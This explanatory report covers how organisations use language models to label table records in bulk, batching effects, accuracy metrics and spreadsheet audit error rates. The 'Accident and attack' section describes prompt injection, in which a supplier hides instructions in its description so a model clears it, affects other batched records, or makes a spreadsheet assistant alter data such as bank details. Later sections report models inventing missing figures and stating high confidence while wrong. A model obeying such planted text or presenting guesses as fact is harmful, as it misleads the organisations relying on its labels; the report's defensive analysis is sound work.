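# Errors and injection attacks when language models process tables in bulk

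## How language models process tables in bulk

A large language model is a program that takes text and predicts, piece by piece, the text that should follow. If the text ends with a request to sort a sentence into one of two categories, the most likely continuation is the name of a category, so a model that drafts letters can also fill a column of a table. Organisations now use models this way on tables too long for staff to read through, such as lists of contracts, grants or suppliers. Each row is called a record, and the model's output for that record is called a label. A label may be a category, a score or a figure extracted from the text.

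Researchers use language models to label records in bulk largely because it is cheap. Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, cite projects that labelled millions of social media posts and hundreds of thousands of academic texts. In their own experiment, they produced 963,151 labels for about $152. The money is saved because people no longer read the records, so few people can notice a wrong label.

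### From records to a decision

Suppose a purchasing department keeps a table of 10,000 suppliers and wants to know which are high-risk. Each record holds an identifier, fixed fields such as country and turnover, and a paragraph in which the supplier describes its business. The records come in through web forms, e-mailed files or another company's database, and end up in a spreadsheet or a plain-text table.

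Someone then writes a prompt, the text that tells the model what to do. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026) divide it into two parts in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*. The system prompt describes the task, the meaning of each label and the form of the answer, and stays the same for the whole table. The user prompt contains the record. A short program goes through the table, inserts each record into the user prompt template, sends the request and stores the reply under the record's identifier. Both parts reach the model as text, so a supplier's description of itself is in the same input as the department's instructions.

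Models tend to answer in sentences unless told otherwise. When Fang and colleagues had a model score how specific a student's study goal was, on a scale from 0 to 2, it wrote several paragraphs before giving a score of 1. They recommend structured output, a setting that forces the reply into a fixed form, in this case a whole number from 0 to 2. This makes the reply easy to store but doesn't make the score more accurate, and a wrong score in the correct form will still pass a format check.

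Writing the labels back into the table is mostly clerical, but labels can be lost or attached to the wrong rows. *AI_CLASSIFY*, a labelling function in Snowflake's cloud database, returns an empty value by default when it cannot process a record, and the query continues. If 300 suppliers came back empty, a formula counting the cells marked "high-risk" would leave them out without warning, as if they were safe. OpenAI's *Batch API*, which takes many requests in one file, may return results in a different order, and OpenAI tells users to match them by identifier. A clerk who pasted the results back in the order they arrived could give suppliers each other's labels.

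A second run may produce a different column. Fang and colleagues suggest settings that reduce random variation, but some remains, and companies that host models can change the models without notice. Databricks warns in its documentation that it may replace the model behind *ai_classify*, another labelling function for databases, when a better one appears.

People then use the labels to filter the sheet to high-risk suppliers, count those suppliers for a board paper, or hold back a payment. By this stage the labels look like any other cells, and any errors in them affect the later work. Fang and colleagues point out that these errors can bias statistical analysis even when accuracy looks high.

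### Three ways of giving records to a model

In most published research, each request to the model contains one record. Pipal and colleagues call this practice nearly universal and wasteful. Assigning four labels to each of 100,000 texts takes 400,000 requests if each label is requested separately, and every request repeats the instructions. However, keeping records in separate requests prevents the text of one from affecting the label of another.

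Several companies sell ready-made tools for processing tables in bulk. The Snowflake and Databricks functions take a column of text and a list of categories and return a label for each row. Databricks will also return a confidence score and a short written rationale if the user asks for them. In Google Sheets, a user writes an AI formula that refers to one record and copies it down the column, and Google generates results for up to 350 selected cells at a time. Microsoft tested a similar function in Excel but withdrew it on 14 September 2026, according to Microsoft's *COPILOT Function*. Labels that the function had already produced stay in workbooks as stored values until their cells recalculate, when an error message replaces them.

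Users of Google's BigQuery database could easily miss that a large model may not label most of their table. BigQuery's labelling functions normally call a model for every row, but Google Cloud's *Optimize AI function costs* describes a cheaper mode for tables of about 3,000 rows or more. This mode is the default when the user supplies embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each text). Gemini, Google's large model, labels only a small sample, and BigQuery trains a much smaller model on those labels to handle most of the table. BigQuery checks the small model's quality against Gemini's labels rather than people's, so a mistake that Gemini makes consistently would pass the check.

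A batch prompt puts several records into one request under a single copy of the instructions. It is different from a batch service, such as OpenAI's Batch API, which accepts up to 50,000 requests in a file, or the one described in Anthropic's *Batch processing*, which accepts up to 100,000. Both companies charge half price for work that can wait up to a day. Anthropic's system handles each request in the file independently. With either service, a request is a batch prompt only if the user puts several records in it.

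Coginiti, which makes data-analysis software, explains in its tutorial *Process large datasets with LLM blocks* that 50 customer-support tickets take 50 requests if sent one at a time, or five if sent in batches of ten. Some software batches records automatically. *Beyond Quacking* (Dorbani, Yasser and colleagues, 2025) describes a DuckDB database extension, now called Flock, that puts as many records in each prompt as will fit. If the model rejects the prompt as too long, Flock cuts the number of records by 10% and tries again. Users can also set the batch size to one, which Dorbani and colleagues think may reduce inaccuracies.

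The loss of accuracy from batching depends on the batch size and, even more, on the model. Pipal and colleagues ran eight commercial models on 3,962 tweets already labelled by trained people, with between 1 and 1,000 tweets per prompt. With up to 100 tweets per prompt, six of the eight models lost less than two percentage points of accuracy compared with single requests, while the cost fell by more than 80%. At 250 and above, two small OpenAI models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, lost 27 to 36 points, and the program collecting their replies could not read many of them. Asking for up to about ten labels per record at once was also fairly safe. The tweets were short English texts on one subject, and each condition ran once, so a department with long supplier files should run its own test before relying on the figure of 100. OpenAI's current batch example uses a later model, GPT-6 Luna, which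 the study did not test.

Other tests found problems at different batch sizes. In *Towards Cost-effective LLMs Routing with Batch Prompting* (2026), three of Alibaba's Qwen3 models lost accuracy sharply as batches grew towards 64 queries. *Best of Both Worlds* (2026), which used the now old GPT-3.5 as its baseline, found that quality held steady as batches grew from 10 records to 50, but the share of records that received no label rose from 2.9% to 41.5%. An accuracy score that covers only the returned labels would not reflect this increase.

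Grouping records can also improve accuracy. *Navigating the Prompt Space* (2026) tested two older models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and found that in more than half of the set-ups, some larger batch gave more accurate labels than one text per request, although accuracy dropped markedly at 1,000 texts per request. Pipal and colleagues saw a similar effect when sorting tweets by topic, and suggest that the neighbouring tweets may show the model where the boundaries between categories lie. If they are right, a supplier's label depends partly on which other suppliers are in the same request.

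The remaining arrangement is an assistant inside the workbook. The user types a request in a side panel, and the assistant reads cells, decides which to edit, and edits them. Anthropic's *Use Claude for Excel* lists uses such as sorting transactions into expense types and scoring sales leads. Claude reads the whole open workbook, including formulas, and highlights the cells it updates. Copilot in Excel, which can run on Anthropic's or OpenAI's models, has a chat mode that does not change the sheet and an edit mode that does. Microsoft's *What is Copilot in Excel?* says that once the user saves, everyone with access to the file sees the changes. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Excel and Google Sheets* describes a similar product and advises users to duplicate the file before important work.

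An assistant with editing rights can change more than the model can in the other arrangements. A labelling function only returns a value to the column where the user put it, while the assistant can alter the supplier's bank details, the formula that adds up the column, or another sheet. It may also be able to reach outside the workbook, since all three products can search the web.

### Counting right and wrong labels

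Judging whether a label is wrong requires a reference label, which is treated as correct and usually comes from trained people working to written definitions. In Pipal and colleagues' test, two research assistants labelled each tweet separately and then settled their disagreements. They had initially differed on between 6% and 21% of labels, depending on the question. Reference labels therefore contain errors too, and some apparent model errors may be reviewers' mistakes.

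Suppose, then, that reviewers have somehow examined all 10,000 suppliers and that their labels are right. They find 400 high-risk suppliers. The department compares the model's labels with theirs:

| | Truly high-risk | Truly not high-risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags as high-risk | 360 | 480 | 840 |
| Model clears | 40 | 9,120 | 9,160 |
| Total | 400 | 9,600 | 10,000 |

Prevalence is the share of records that truly belong to a category, here 400 high-risk suppliers out of 10,000, or 4%. Sensitivity is the share of truly high-risk suppliers that the model flags, 360 out of 400, or 90%. Specificity is the share of the other suppliers that the model correctly leaves unflagged, 9,120 out of 9,600, or 95%. Precision is the share of flagged suppliers that are truly high-risk, 360 out of 840, or about 43%.

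Overall accuracy, the share of all labels that are right, is 94.8%. A model that flagged nobody would score higher, at 96%, because it would be right about all 9,600 ordinary suppliers, but it would find none of the suppliers the department was looking for. When a category is rare, overall accuracy mostly measures how well the model labels the records outside that category.

Prevalence also affects how far a test result carries over to the real table. Fang and colleagues advise researchers to balance their reference labels across categories so that common ones do not dominate the test. This suits sensitivity and specificity, which are each measured within one group, but precision changes with the mix of groups. In a balanced test of 200 high-risk and 200 ordinary suppliers, the same model would flag 180 correctly and 10 incorrectly, a precision of about 95%.

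### Accident and attack

All 520 mistakes in the table could be accidents. The model may have misread a description, or the department may have defined "high-risk" loosely. But accidental mistakes may still be more common in some records than in others. Snowflake recommends plain English input for its function and advises against other languages, so a department using it might well see more mistakes about foreign suppliers than domestic ones. Errors are systematic if they tend to go in one direction or affect one kind of record more often, and they do not average out in a larger table.

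An attacker causes a mistake on purpose by writing text into a record. The model may treat the text as an instruction (prompt injection), or the spreadsheet program may treat it as a formula (formula injection).

The supplier table is open to both accidental error and attack because its records contain text written by outsiders who may gain from the label. A supplier can benefit without an attack by describing itself in flattering terms. If the model has little else to go on, its mistakes will tend to favour the supplier. A dishonest supplier could put hostile text in the same description. A sensitivity of 90% offers little protection against this, because it is an average over records that, as far as anyone knows, were not written to defeat the model. If one high-risk supplier tricks the model into clearing it, the number caught falls from 360 to 359 and the sensitivity from 90% to 89.75%,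 a change that no routine check would pick up.

How much a hostile instruction in a record can affect depends on how the model receives the record. If each request contains one record, the instruction can distort that record's label. In a batch prompt, it could also affect the labels of other suppliers' records. With a spreadsheet assistant, the instruction can affect the whole workbook. Anthropic tells customers not to use Claude for Excel on spreadsheets from untrusted outside sources, such as vendor files and data imports, a category that includes most supplier tables.

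## Error rates found in spreadsheet audits

The supplier table ends up in a spreadsheet, and spreadsheets contained errors long before language models filled in their columns. Accountants and researchers have been checking working spreadsheets since the 1980s. Their best-known result, drawn from a small and mixed set of audits, is that 94% of spreadsheets contain at least one error. Because this figure counts whole spreadsheets, comparing it with the share of records a model mislabels, such as 5%, can make the model look misleadingly good.

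### Cells and workbooks

The cell error rate is the share of spreadsheet cells, usually formula cells, that contain an error. A formula cell calculates its value from other cells, for instance by adding up a column. The 94% is the share of workbooks, or spreadsheet files, with at least one error. If 50 workbooks each have two wrong formulas out of 200, their cell error rate is 1%, but all 50 contain an error.

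A wrong formula also makes the cells that depend on it wrong. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (Aurigemma and Panko, 2010) describes the usual practice of counting an error once, in the cell where it arises. Copied formulas are harder to treat consistently. If a clerk copies one faulty formula down 10,000 rows, 10,000 cells are wrong but the clerk has made one mistake. Some auditors therefore divide the error count by the number of unique formulas. Others divide by all formula cells, or by every cell in the workbook, so two published rates may not be comparable.

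### What auditors and experimenters found

*Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000) combined seven field audits, which are inspections of spreadsheets that organisations use. The auditors found errors in 24% of 367 spreadsheets. However, 273 of these came from a single study by the British tax authorities, who counted only errors large enough to require an additional tax payment and found them in 11% of files. Auditors found errors in 91% of the 54 spreadsheets they examined from 1997 onwards. Panko gives these later audits more weight because the auditors generally used better methods.

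The share of audited spreadsheets found to contain errors rose to 94% when Panko added newer audits, chiefly one in which Mercer consultants found problems in all 30 project-finance models they examined. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) gives the total as 85 spreadsheets. An earlier version of the average covered 88 spreadsheets and also came to 94%. Auditors had reported cell error rates for 43 of those 88, and the average was 5.2%.

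*Spreadsheet Errors and Decision Making* (Caulkins, Morrison and Weidemann, 2005) cites a much lower figure alongside Panko's: an average of 46% of spreadsheets had errors across a dozen studies that Kruck and colleagues reviewed in 2003. This is a simple average, in which a study of two spreadsheets counts as much as a study of 200, whereas Panko weights each study by its number of spreadsheets. Weighting can raise or lower the average considerably. For the seven audits in Panko's 2000 paper, it lowers the average from 71% to 24%. Panko's 94% also leaves out most of the older audits, which tended to find fewer errors.

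Laboratory studies avoid one weakness of field audits because the experimenter knows the right answer. Participants receive a written problem and build a spreadsheet to solve it. In one task, business students projected two years of income for a maker of microwave slow cookers. Panko's 2016 paper reports 14 laboratory studies with 967 participants working alone, who made errors in 3.9% of cells on average. In the experiments that Panko had collected by 2000, 51% of the spreadsheets contained an error, although most had only 25 to 50 cells.

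Working in groups reduced errors in some of these experiments. On one task, individuals made errors in 4.6% of cells and groups of three in 1.0%. On another task, MBA students with at least 250 hours of spreadsheet development experience made errors in 1.1% of cells, compared with 2.1% for those with little or none, but the samples were small and the difference was not statistically significant.

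*Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (Powell, Lawson and Baker, 2008) reports two rounds of audits by a team at Dartmouth College. In the first, the team audited 50 working spreadsheets and found errors in 0.8% to 1.8% of formula cells, depending on the definition of an error. The team could not consult the people who had built the spreadsheets, so when it was unsure whether a suspicious formula was wrong, it sometimes did not count it as an error.

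In the second round of audits, volunteers in five organisations supplied 25 spreadsheets. Two researchers audited each one independently, and the team then discussed every suspected error with the developer. Of 381 issues, 117 were errors. Sixteen of the 25 spreadsheets (64%) had at least one error.

The team also corrected the errors and recorded how much the results changed. Forty-seven of the 117 corrections changed nothing, often because the formula pointed to the wrong cell but that cell held the same value as the right one. The team could calculate a percentage change for 66 of the others, and 47 of those changes were below 10%. Four errors changed a result by more than 100%, and the largest error in dollar terms exceeded $100 million.

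*Study finds 94% of business spreadsheets have critical errors* (2024), a press release on Phys.org, presents the 94% as a new finding, but the paper behind it cites two earlier works for the figure in its introduction. That paper, *Spreadsheet quality assurance* (Poon, Lau and colleagues, 2023), is a review of 122 papers and did not audit any spreadsheets.

Other recent work also gives no new error rate for spreadsheets in general. *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure* (Thorne and Collins, 2026) classifies 121 failures that became public between 1995 and 2026. Ordinary mistakes in formulas, data entry and data handling accounted for 71 of them. These cases cannot show how common errors are, because errors that go unnoticed or that staff catch in time rarely reach the news. Thorne and Collins take their error rates from the older studies, which they summarise as finding errors in roughly 1%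 to 5% of cells.

*Kale* (2026) reports much higher error rates from an experiment with tasks built around five known risks in spreadsheet work. Participants using Sheets made the expected error at rates between 30% and 83% for four of the risks, and nobody made it for the fifth. The authors compare these rates with Panko's 3.9%, but tasks designed to provoke a particular mistake will produce it more often than everyday work does, so the comparison provides little evidence about how many cells are wrong in an ordinary workbook.

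### The chance of at least one error

A low cell error rate is compatible with errors in nearly every large workbook. Let *e* be the chance that any one formula is wrong, so that the chance it is right is 1 − *e*. If a workbook has *n* unique formulas and errors in them are independent, the chance that all of them are right is (1 − *e*) multiplied by itself *n* times, or (1 − *e*)^*n*. The chance of at least one error is therefore:

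1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*

At an error rate of 1%, a workbook with 150 unique formulas has a 78% chance of containing an error, and one with 350 has a 97% chance. The table also includes the lowest cell error rate in Panko's collection of field audits, about 0.4%, and the laboratory average of 3.9%.

| Unique formulas | Error rate 0.4% | Error rate 1% | Error rate 3.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4% | 10% | 33% |
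| 50 | 18% | 39% | 86% |
| 150 | 45% | 78% | over 99% |
| 350 | 75% | 97% | over 99% |

Many business workbooks are larger than this. The 30 project-finance models in Panko's average had a mean of 2,182 unique formulas. A workbook with that many formulas would almost certainly contain an error at any of the error rates in the table.

The calculation assumes that every formula is equally likely to be wrong and that errors occur independently. Real workbooks do not fit these assumptions well. In the second Dartmouth round, two spreadsheets contained 66 of the 117 errors. If the errors had fallen at random across 25 workbooks of equal size, fewer than one workbook would have been free of errors on average, but the team found nine. Differences in workbook size explain some of the gap, but the quality of the work also varied. All five spreadsheets from one small consulting firm were free of errors,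 and the researchers called them "works of art".

When errors cluster like this, the formula overstates the share of workbooks that contain an error. In the most extreme case, where a workbook's formulas are either all right or all wrong, the chance of at least one error is *e*, however many formulas there are.

Panko also applies the calculation to chains of formulas that lead to a final result, reasoning that if any formula in the chain is wrong, the final result will be wrong too. The Dartmouth results suggest this is too pessimistic for working spreadsheets, since four in ten of the errors found there changed no result.

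### The dispute over the 94% figure

The Dartmouth team also reviewed the studies behind Panko's average. In *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors*, Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008) point out that three of the seven sources were unpublished and that most gave little or no information about what counted as an error or how the auditors looked for errors.

Their most damaging criticism is of the 30 project-finance models, which make up 70% of the sample behind the 5.2% cell error rate. The Mercer consultants reported raising "issues" about 6.9% of unique formulas. They did not say how many of these issues were errors, and they reviewed first versions, which the developers then revised six times on average. Without these 30 models, the average cell error rate falls from 5.2% to about 1.3% in the remaining 13 spreadsheets. The share of workbooks with errors falls only from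 94% to 91%.

In the Dartmouth team's second round, less than a third of the issues turned out to be errors. If the same share applied to the Mercer models, the 6.9% would fall to about 2%. This estimate is rough, since the two groups of auditors may have differed on what to question.

The other audits also differed in what they counted as an error. The accounting firm Coopers & Lybrand counted spreadsheets whose results were off by at least 5%, while its competitor KPMG counted "major errors". In an audit of three large industrial workbooks, Clermont and colleagues found 1,832 error cells out of 60,446, or 3%. Only 241 of these, or 0.4% of all cells, were quantitative errors, meaning that a number was wrong. The rest were practices that might cause trouble later.

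The audits also did not draw workbooks at random from all those in use. Accounting firms see only the files that clients send them. A client may send its most important workbook, which staff built with special care, or one it already distrusts, so the audited files could have more or fewer errors than is typical. The Dartmouth volunteers chose their own files, and the team had asked for workbooks whose developers understood them well.

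Powell and colleagues consider the effects of errors the least studied part of the subject. Finding an error in a workbook does not show that anyone lost money or made a bad decision because of it. Public failures show that the effect depends heavily on what people use the workbook for. Thorne and Collins describe a £5.2 million arithmetic error that contributed to the collapse of Conviviality, an already fragile British drinks company. Snyder County, Pennsylvania, made a similar kind of error, and discovering it brought the county about $330,000 in unexpected revenue.

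Panko responds to doubts about the spreadsheet studies by arguing that the flaws of any one study matter less when studies of different kinds of work, using different methods, find similar error rates. In *Thinking is Bad* (Panko, 2008), he compares the spreadsheet studies with a century of research on human error. People make mistakes in about 0.2% to 0.5% of simple actions, such as typing a word, and in about 2% to 5% of more complex ones, such as writing a sentence or a line of program code. Writing a formula is one of the more complex actions. Panko's 2016 paper adds four large collections of industrial software inspections, in which the average error rate ranged from 1.9% to 3.7% of lines.

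This is good evidence of how often people make errors while building something, but weaker evidence of how many errors remain in a finished workbook. Software companies start with similar error rates but spend 30% to 40% of their development effort on testing and inspection, and only 0.1% to 0.2% of lines are wrong when a program ships, according to Aurigemma and Panko. They believe that spreadsheets keep most of their original errors because few organisations test them thoroughly. The Dartmouth range of 0.8% to 1.8% lies between the initial error rate and the rate in shipped software, as one would expect if spreadsheet developers catch some of their errors but not most.

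Aurigemma and Panko suspect that the true rate is higher than the Dartmouth team found. In the first round, the auditors spent an average of 3.25 hours per spreadsheet, whereas commercial inspections in Panko's experience take about 50 hours per person. People overlook many errors even when they read every cell, so a quick audit probably misses many. The auditors also did not talk to the developers, which would have helped them spot formulas that were internally consistent but based on a misunderstanding of the business. Both objections are reasonable, but the second round shows that talking to developers can also lower the count, because they explained away many formulas that had looked wrong.

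The two sides disagree less about how often errors occur than the argument over 94% suggests. Powell and colleagues do not claim that errors are rare. Even their lowest rate, 0.8%, gives a workbook with 150 unique formulas a 70% chance of containing an error if errors are independent. The exact figure of 94% has little support as an estimate for spreadsheets in general, but the claim that most large workbooks contain an error is much better supported. How often those errors do harm remains largely unmeasured.

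### From formulas to model labels

In the supplier example, the model gave 520 wrong labels in 10,000, an error rate of 5.2%. This happens to equal the average cell error rate in Panko's field audits, but the two kinds of error have very different consequences.

If the formula that counts high-risk suppliers stops at row 9,000 by mistake, that one faulty cell leaves a tenth of the table out of the count, whereas a single wrong label changes the count by one. But an auditor can find the faulty formula by reading one cell and correct it in a minute. To find 520 wrong labels, someone has to go back to the suppliers' descriptions.

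Spreadsheet auditors have mostly checked formulas rather than the data that formulas use, which includes labels. Powell and colleagues found that the data in most spreadsheets was undocumented and that there was no practical way to check it. Yet when Caulkins and colleagues interviewed 45 managers and analysts about spreadsheet errors, 76% mentioned inaccurate data, the most frequently mentioned kind of error. A thorough audit of the department's formulas could therefore find no errors and still leave all 520 wrong labels in the sheet.

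A mistake in the prompt is the closer equivalent of a wrong formula. If the department defines "high-risk" badly, the model applies the bad definition to every supplier, much as a spreadsheet repeats a faulty formula down a column. Thorne and Collins think AI tools that write formulas may reduce typing slips, but that a wrong formula may then be wrong everywhere people reuse it. Errors that share a cause are not independent, and models also make correlated errors when the prompt is sound.

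As with spreadsheets, small error rates matter when a language model processes a large table. The expected number of wrong labels is the error rate multiplied by the number of records. With 10,000 records and an error rate of 1%, it is 100, whether or not the errors are independent. Dependence affects how far the actual number may differ from 100. The expected number is more informative than the chance of at least one error, which is practically 100% in this example.

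Some of the managers Caulkins and colleagues interviewed considered informal checks sufficient, because they trusted a person to notice any gross error in a result. A person may notice a total that is ten times too large, but is less likely to notice wrong labels scattered through a long column, since these look just like correct ones.

The research on human error is also a reason to compare models with people doing the same work rather than with perfection. An organisation that rejects a model for getting 3% of labels wrong may go back to staff who get more wrong. But the laboratory average of 3.9% is not a suitable human benchmark, because it describes people building formulas from a written problem. Sorting suppliers by risk requires judgement about loosely written text, which careful people often interpret differently, as Pipal and colleagues' research assistants did with tweets. The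 department would have to give the model and its staff the same supplier records, and score both against the same reference labels, to find out whether the model is worse.

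## How models get records wrong, and why the mistakes are not independent

Researchers have compared models with people on tweets, speeches, tutoring dialogues and scientific abstracts. The results vary so much between tasks that the purchasing department could not use a single error rate to predict its own results. Some of the variation comes from the models and some from categories that people also apply inconsistently. The mistakes also tend to share causes, so totals are less certain and second opinions less useful than they appear.

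### Six kinds of mistake

| Mistake | Example in the supplier table |
|---|---|
| Wrong category | The model clears a supplier whose description mentions two recent loan defaults. |
| Wrong extracted figure | A supplier gives its turnover for this year and last year, and the model records last year's. |
| Answer where information is missing | The description gives no founding year, and the model enters 2011. |
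| Judgement on truncated text | The import program cuts the description at 2,000 characters, which removes a paragraph about a fraud case, and the model clears the supplier. |
| Skipped or misaligned row | The model returns 19 labels for 20 suppliers, and every supplier after the gap receives its neighbour's label. |
| Different answers on repeated runs | The model flags a supplier on Monday and clears it on Tuesday, with the same prompt and the same text. |

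When labels form a scale, some errors matter more than others. In *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) distinguish between labels one step from the reference label and those two or more steps away. Scoring a supplier's risk as 3 instead of 2 may reflect an unclear boundary, while scoring it as 4 instead of 1 suggests that the model misunderstood the text or the scale.

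Wrong figures are often real numbers taken from the wrong place. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, sometimes confused the rows and columns of a table. In other cases, the source gave a figure for a different year or unit from the one requested. Checking that the figure appears somewhere in the record would miss many of these errors, but it would catch invented values, such as some of the contract values that a US government tool got wrong.

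In the same paper, a system asked about someone's role during a particular period inferred it from nearby biographical details instead of reporting that it had no evidence. Two benchmarks, both named ExtractBench, score such mistakes differently. The February version, *ExtractBench* (2026), counts invented values separately from omitted ones, because inventing a value adds false information while omitting one loses true information. The July version, *ExtractBench* (2026), penalises invented values and gives credit for correct blanks. If a department requires a number in every cell, the model has no correct answer when the number is missing, so the output format should allow a blank.

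A label based on truncated text can be a sensible reading of what was left. Fang and colleagues warn that even the best models struggle when the text lacks the information the label is meant to capture. Neither a better model nor a human reviewer would help with the missing fraud case if they saw the same shortened text.

In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), two repeats of an identical set-up gave the same outcome label for 96.7% and 93.3% of items, even at temperature 0, which is supposed to remove most of the randomness from a model's output. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning had a larger effect. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level, was at least 0.91 between identical runs but 0.68 after the rewording. It fell to 0.57 when the researchers replaced the label names with neutral codes but left the definitions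 unchanged. The model evidently relied partly on the meaning of the names, so calling a category "high-risk" rather than "needs review" could change which suppliers the model puts in it.

### Vague categories

Some apparent model errors are reviewers' mistakes, and others arise because the definition of "high-risk" allows more than one answer. An accuracy score counts both as model errors.

Xu and colleagues tried to estimate how much of a model's error comes from the task itself. They took four sets of educational data, such as tutoring dialogues and sentences by language learners, with 150 reference labels each. Two graduate students who had not helped to set the reference labels then labelled a sample from each set, following the same instructions as the model. The researchers treated the students' errors as a sign of how ambiguous the task is. If people get 20% of labels wrong and the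 model gets 30% wrong, the researchers attribute 20/(20 + 30), or 40%, of the model's errors to the task. The task then accounts for 12 percentage points of the model's error rate, and the model for the other 18.

GPT-5 was more accurate than the much older GPT-3.5 on all four tasks. Almost all of the improvement was in the error attributed to the model, while the error attributed to the task changed by less than one percentage point. Some of this stability is built into the formula. If the error rate of the model in the example fell from 30% to 20%, the formula would attribute eight of the ten percentage points to the model and two to the task, whatever the cause. The split is therefore less useful for measuring how ambiguous a task is than for warning that it is ambiguous.

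Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, provide more direct evidence. They took yes-or-no labelling tasks from 14 political science studies, with 100 texts each, and gave the same written instructions to 13 models and three doctoral students, who were the authors. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same end points as kappa. On the seven tasks where the students agreed more with one another, they averaged 0.61, and every model except the oldest scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against them. On the other seven tasks, the students averaged 0.28, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44.

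The models also had trouble with the same texts as the students. Two randomly chosen models disagreed about 8% of the time on texts where the students were unanimous, and about 25% of the time where the students were split. Nakamura and colleagues then rewrote the instructions for one task, with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Agreement among the students rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models improved too, although two small older models did worse with the longer instructions.

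Nakamura and colleagues conclude that disagreement with a person is not enough to show that a model is wrong. This is well supported, but their students had no training or practice round and did not discuss difficult cases. A trained team would probably have agreed more often and set a higher standard for the models. Models and people can also agree and both be wrong, for example if the department's definition leads everyone to overlook the same risk.

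### Measured accuracy of recent models

Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) ran one of the broadest recent tests in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*. They gave 19 language models 18 labelling tasks, with 7,977 items in total, and compared the answers with human reference labels. The models received instructions but no worked examples. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the best typical performance, and it got about 32% of the labels wrong on the median task.

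The table gives results for six of the tasks. The scores are macro-F1, which combines precision and sensitivity for each category and then averages the results, so rare categories count as much as common ones. A perfect score is 100. The last column shows scores for RoBERTa-large, a small older model that other researchers had trained on labelled examples of each task.

| Task | Random guessing | GPT-4 in 2023 | Best language model in 2026 | Small trained model |
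|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figurative language | 25.0 | 17.5 | 92.5 | 99.2 |
| Misinformation | 50.0 | 26.9 | 83.9 | 81.6 |
| Stance | 33.3 | 76.0 | 75.8 | 36.1 |
| Emotion | 16.7 | 50.6 | 61.9 | 71.6 |
| Implicit hate | 16.7 | 3.7 | 59.7 | 62.5 |
| Empathy in peer support | 33.3 | 6.4 | 31.4 | 71.6 |

Models have improved a lot since 2023, but unevenly. The 2026 column slightly overstates their performance, because Ibrahim and Zaki picked the best model for each task after seeing the results. Even so, the small trained model did better on 9 of the 17 tasks for which it had a score.

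The most instructive failure is empathy, where all 19 models scored below random guessing. The small trained model reached 71.6 on the same labels, so the people who set them must have followed a fairly consistent pattern, and ambiguity in the task probably doesn't explain the low scores. The larger models apparently did not get that pattern from the instructions. A department could have the same problem if its experienced staff share an understanding of "high-risk" that nobody has written down.

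Confidence scores did not reliably reveal such failures. Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each permitted label, gave at least 90% confidence to 78% of the empathy items and was right on only 38% of those. Among ordinary language models, GPT-5.6 Sol reported at least 90% confidence for 76% of items on the median task and was right on 74% of those. Claude Opus 5 reported that much confidence less often, for 26% of items, and was right on 86% of them.

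In *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs*, Hilbig (2026) tested nine models on 34 political science tasks with 293 to 500 items each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average F1 (0.668 on a scale from 0 to 1), and the next three models were within 0.021 of it. The task mattered more than the choice among these four. For the commercial models, average F1 fell from 0.70 on tasks with few labels and short instructions to 0.57 on the most complex ones. A department might gain more by splitting a complicated label into simpler questions than by buying a slightly better model, though Hilbig did not test this.

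### Interference between records in a batch prompt

Pipal and colleagues found that accuracy stayed stable for most models with up to 100 tweets per prompt, but many labels can change without affecting accuracy much if the new mistakes roughly balance the corrections. To look for such changes, Hida, Ribeiro and Hida (2026), in *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews*, had two models decide which of 6,642 scientific papers belonged in five literature reviews, first with one paper per prompt and then with 20.

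Batching changed between 1.3% and 14.0% of GPT-5-mini's decisions, depending on the review, and between 5.6% and 26.7% of decisions by Llama 3.3 70B, an older model. In one review, batching raised Llama's overall score, which gives extra weight to finding relevant papers, from 0.37 to 0.46, even though only 29 of the 114 changed decisions were corrections and the other 85 were new mistakes. Some of GPT-5-mini's changes may be ordinary variation between runs, which the study did not measure separately.

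In the one review where about half the papers were relevant, batching cut the share of papers that Llama included by 25 percentage points and the share that GPT-5-mini included by 11. In the four reviews where relevant papers were rarer, batching made Llama include more. Hida and colleagues suggest that a model may compare the papers in a batch and tend to accept a moderate share of them. They could not test this explanation, and the evidence for the drop comes from a single review. If they are right, a model given a batch with 15 high-risk suppliers could clear some of them because they look ordinary next to the others.

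Asking for a total is even riskier than asking for separate labels. In *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) gave 16 models between 2 and 2,000 items in one prompt and asked for a result such as the number of positive film reviews. They used only items that every model had answered correctly when given one at a time. Success rates fell gradually up to about 100 items, then sharply. With 1,000 items or more, no model gave the right total more than 40% of the time.

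This test is strict, because a model that made independent errors on 0.5% of items would get all 200 right only 37% of the time. Chen and colleagues also found that the number of items mattered more than the amount of text. Padding each item with irrelevant sentences more than doubled prompt length but barely changed the success rates. A department that sets its batch size by what fits in the prompt could therefore include too many short records.

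Models seldom warned users about skipped items. In a version of the test that asked for a label for each item as well as the total, models left out items in 171 of 4,620 trials, nearly all with 500 items or more. The reply suggested splitting the work into batches in only 27 of those 171 trials. Hida and colleagues had the model return each paper's identifier beside its decision, which lets a program detect a missing row and keeps the other decisions matched to the right papers.

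Some batch failures are easy to see. With one item per prompt, only 95 of the 147,825 replies in Hilbig's test were unusable, for example because they contained a label that was not on the list. With batch prompts, GPT-5.5 returned unusable output for 68% of the items in one task, and with ten items per prompt the smaller Gemma 4 26B did so for 72% of the items in another. These failures were concentrated in particular combinations of model and task, so a model that succeeds on one table may fail on the next.

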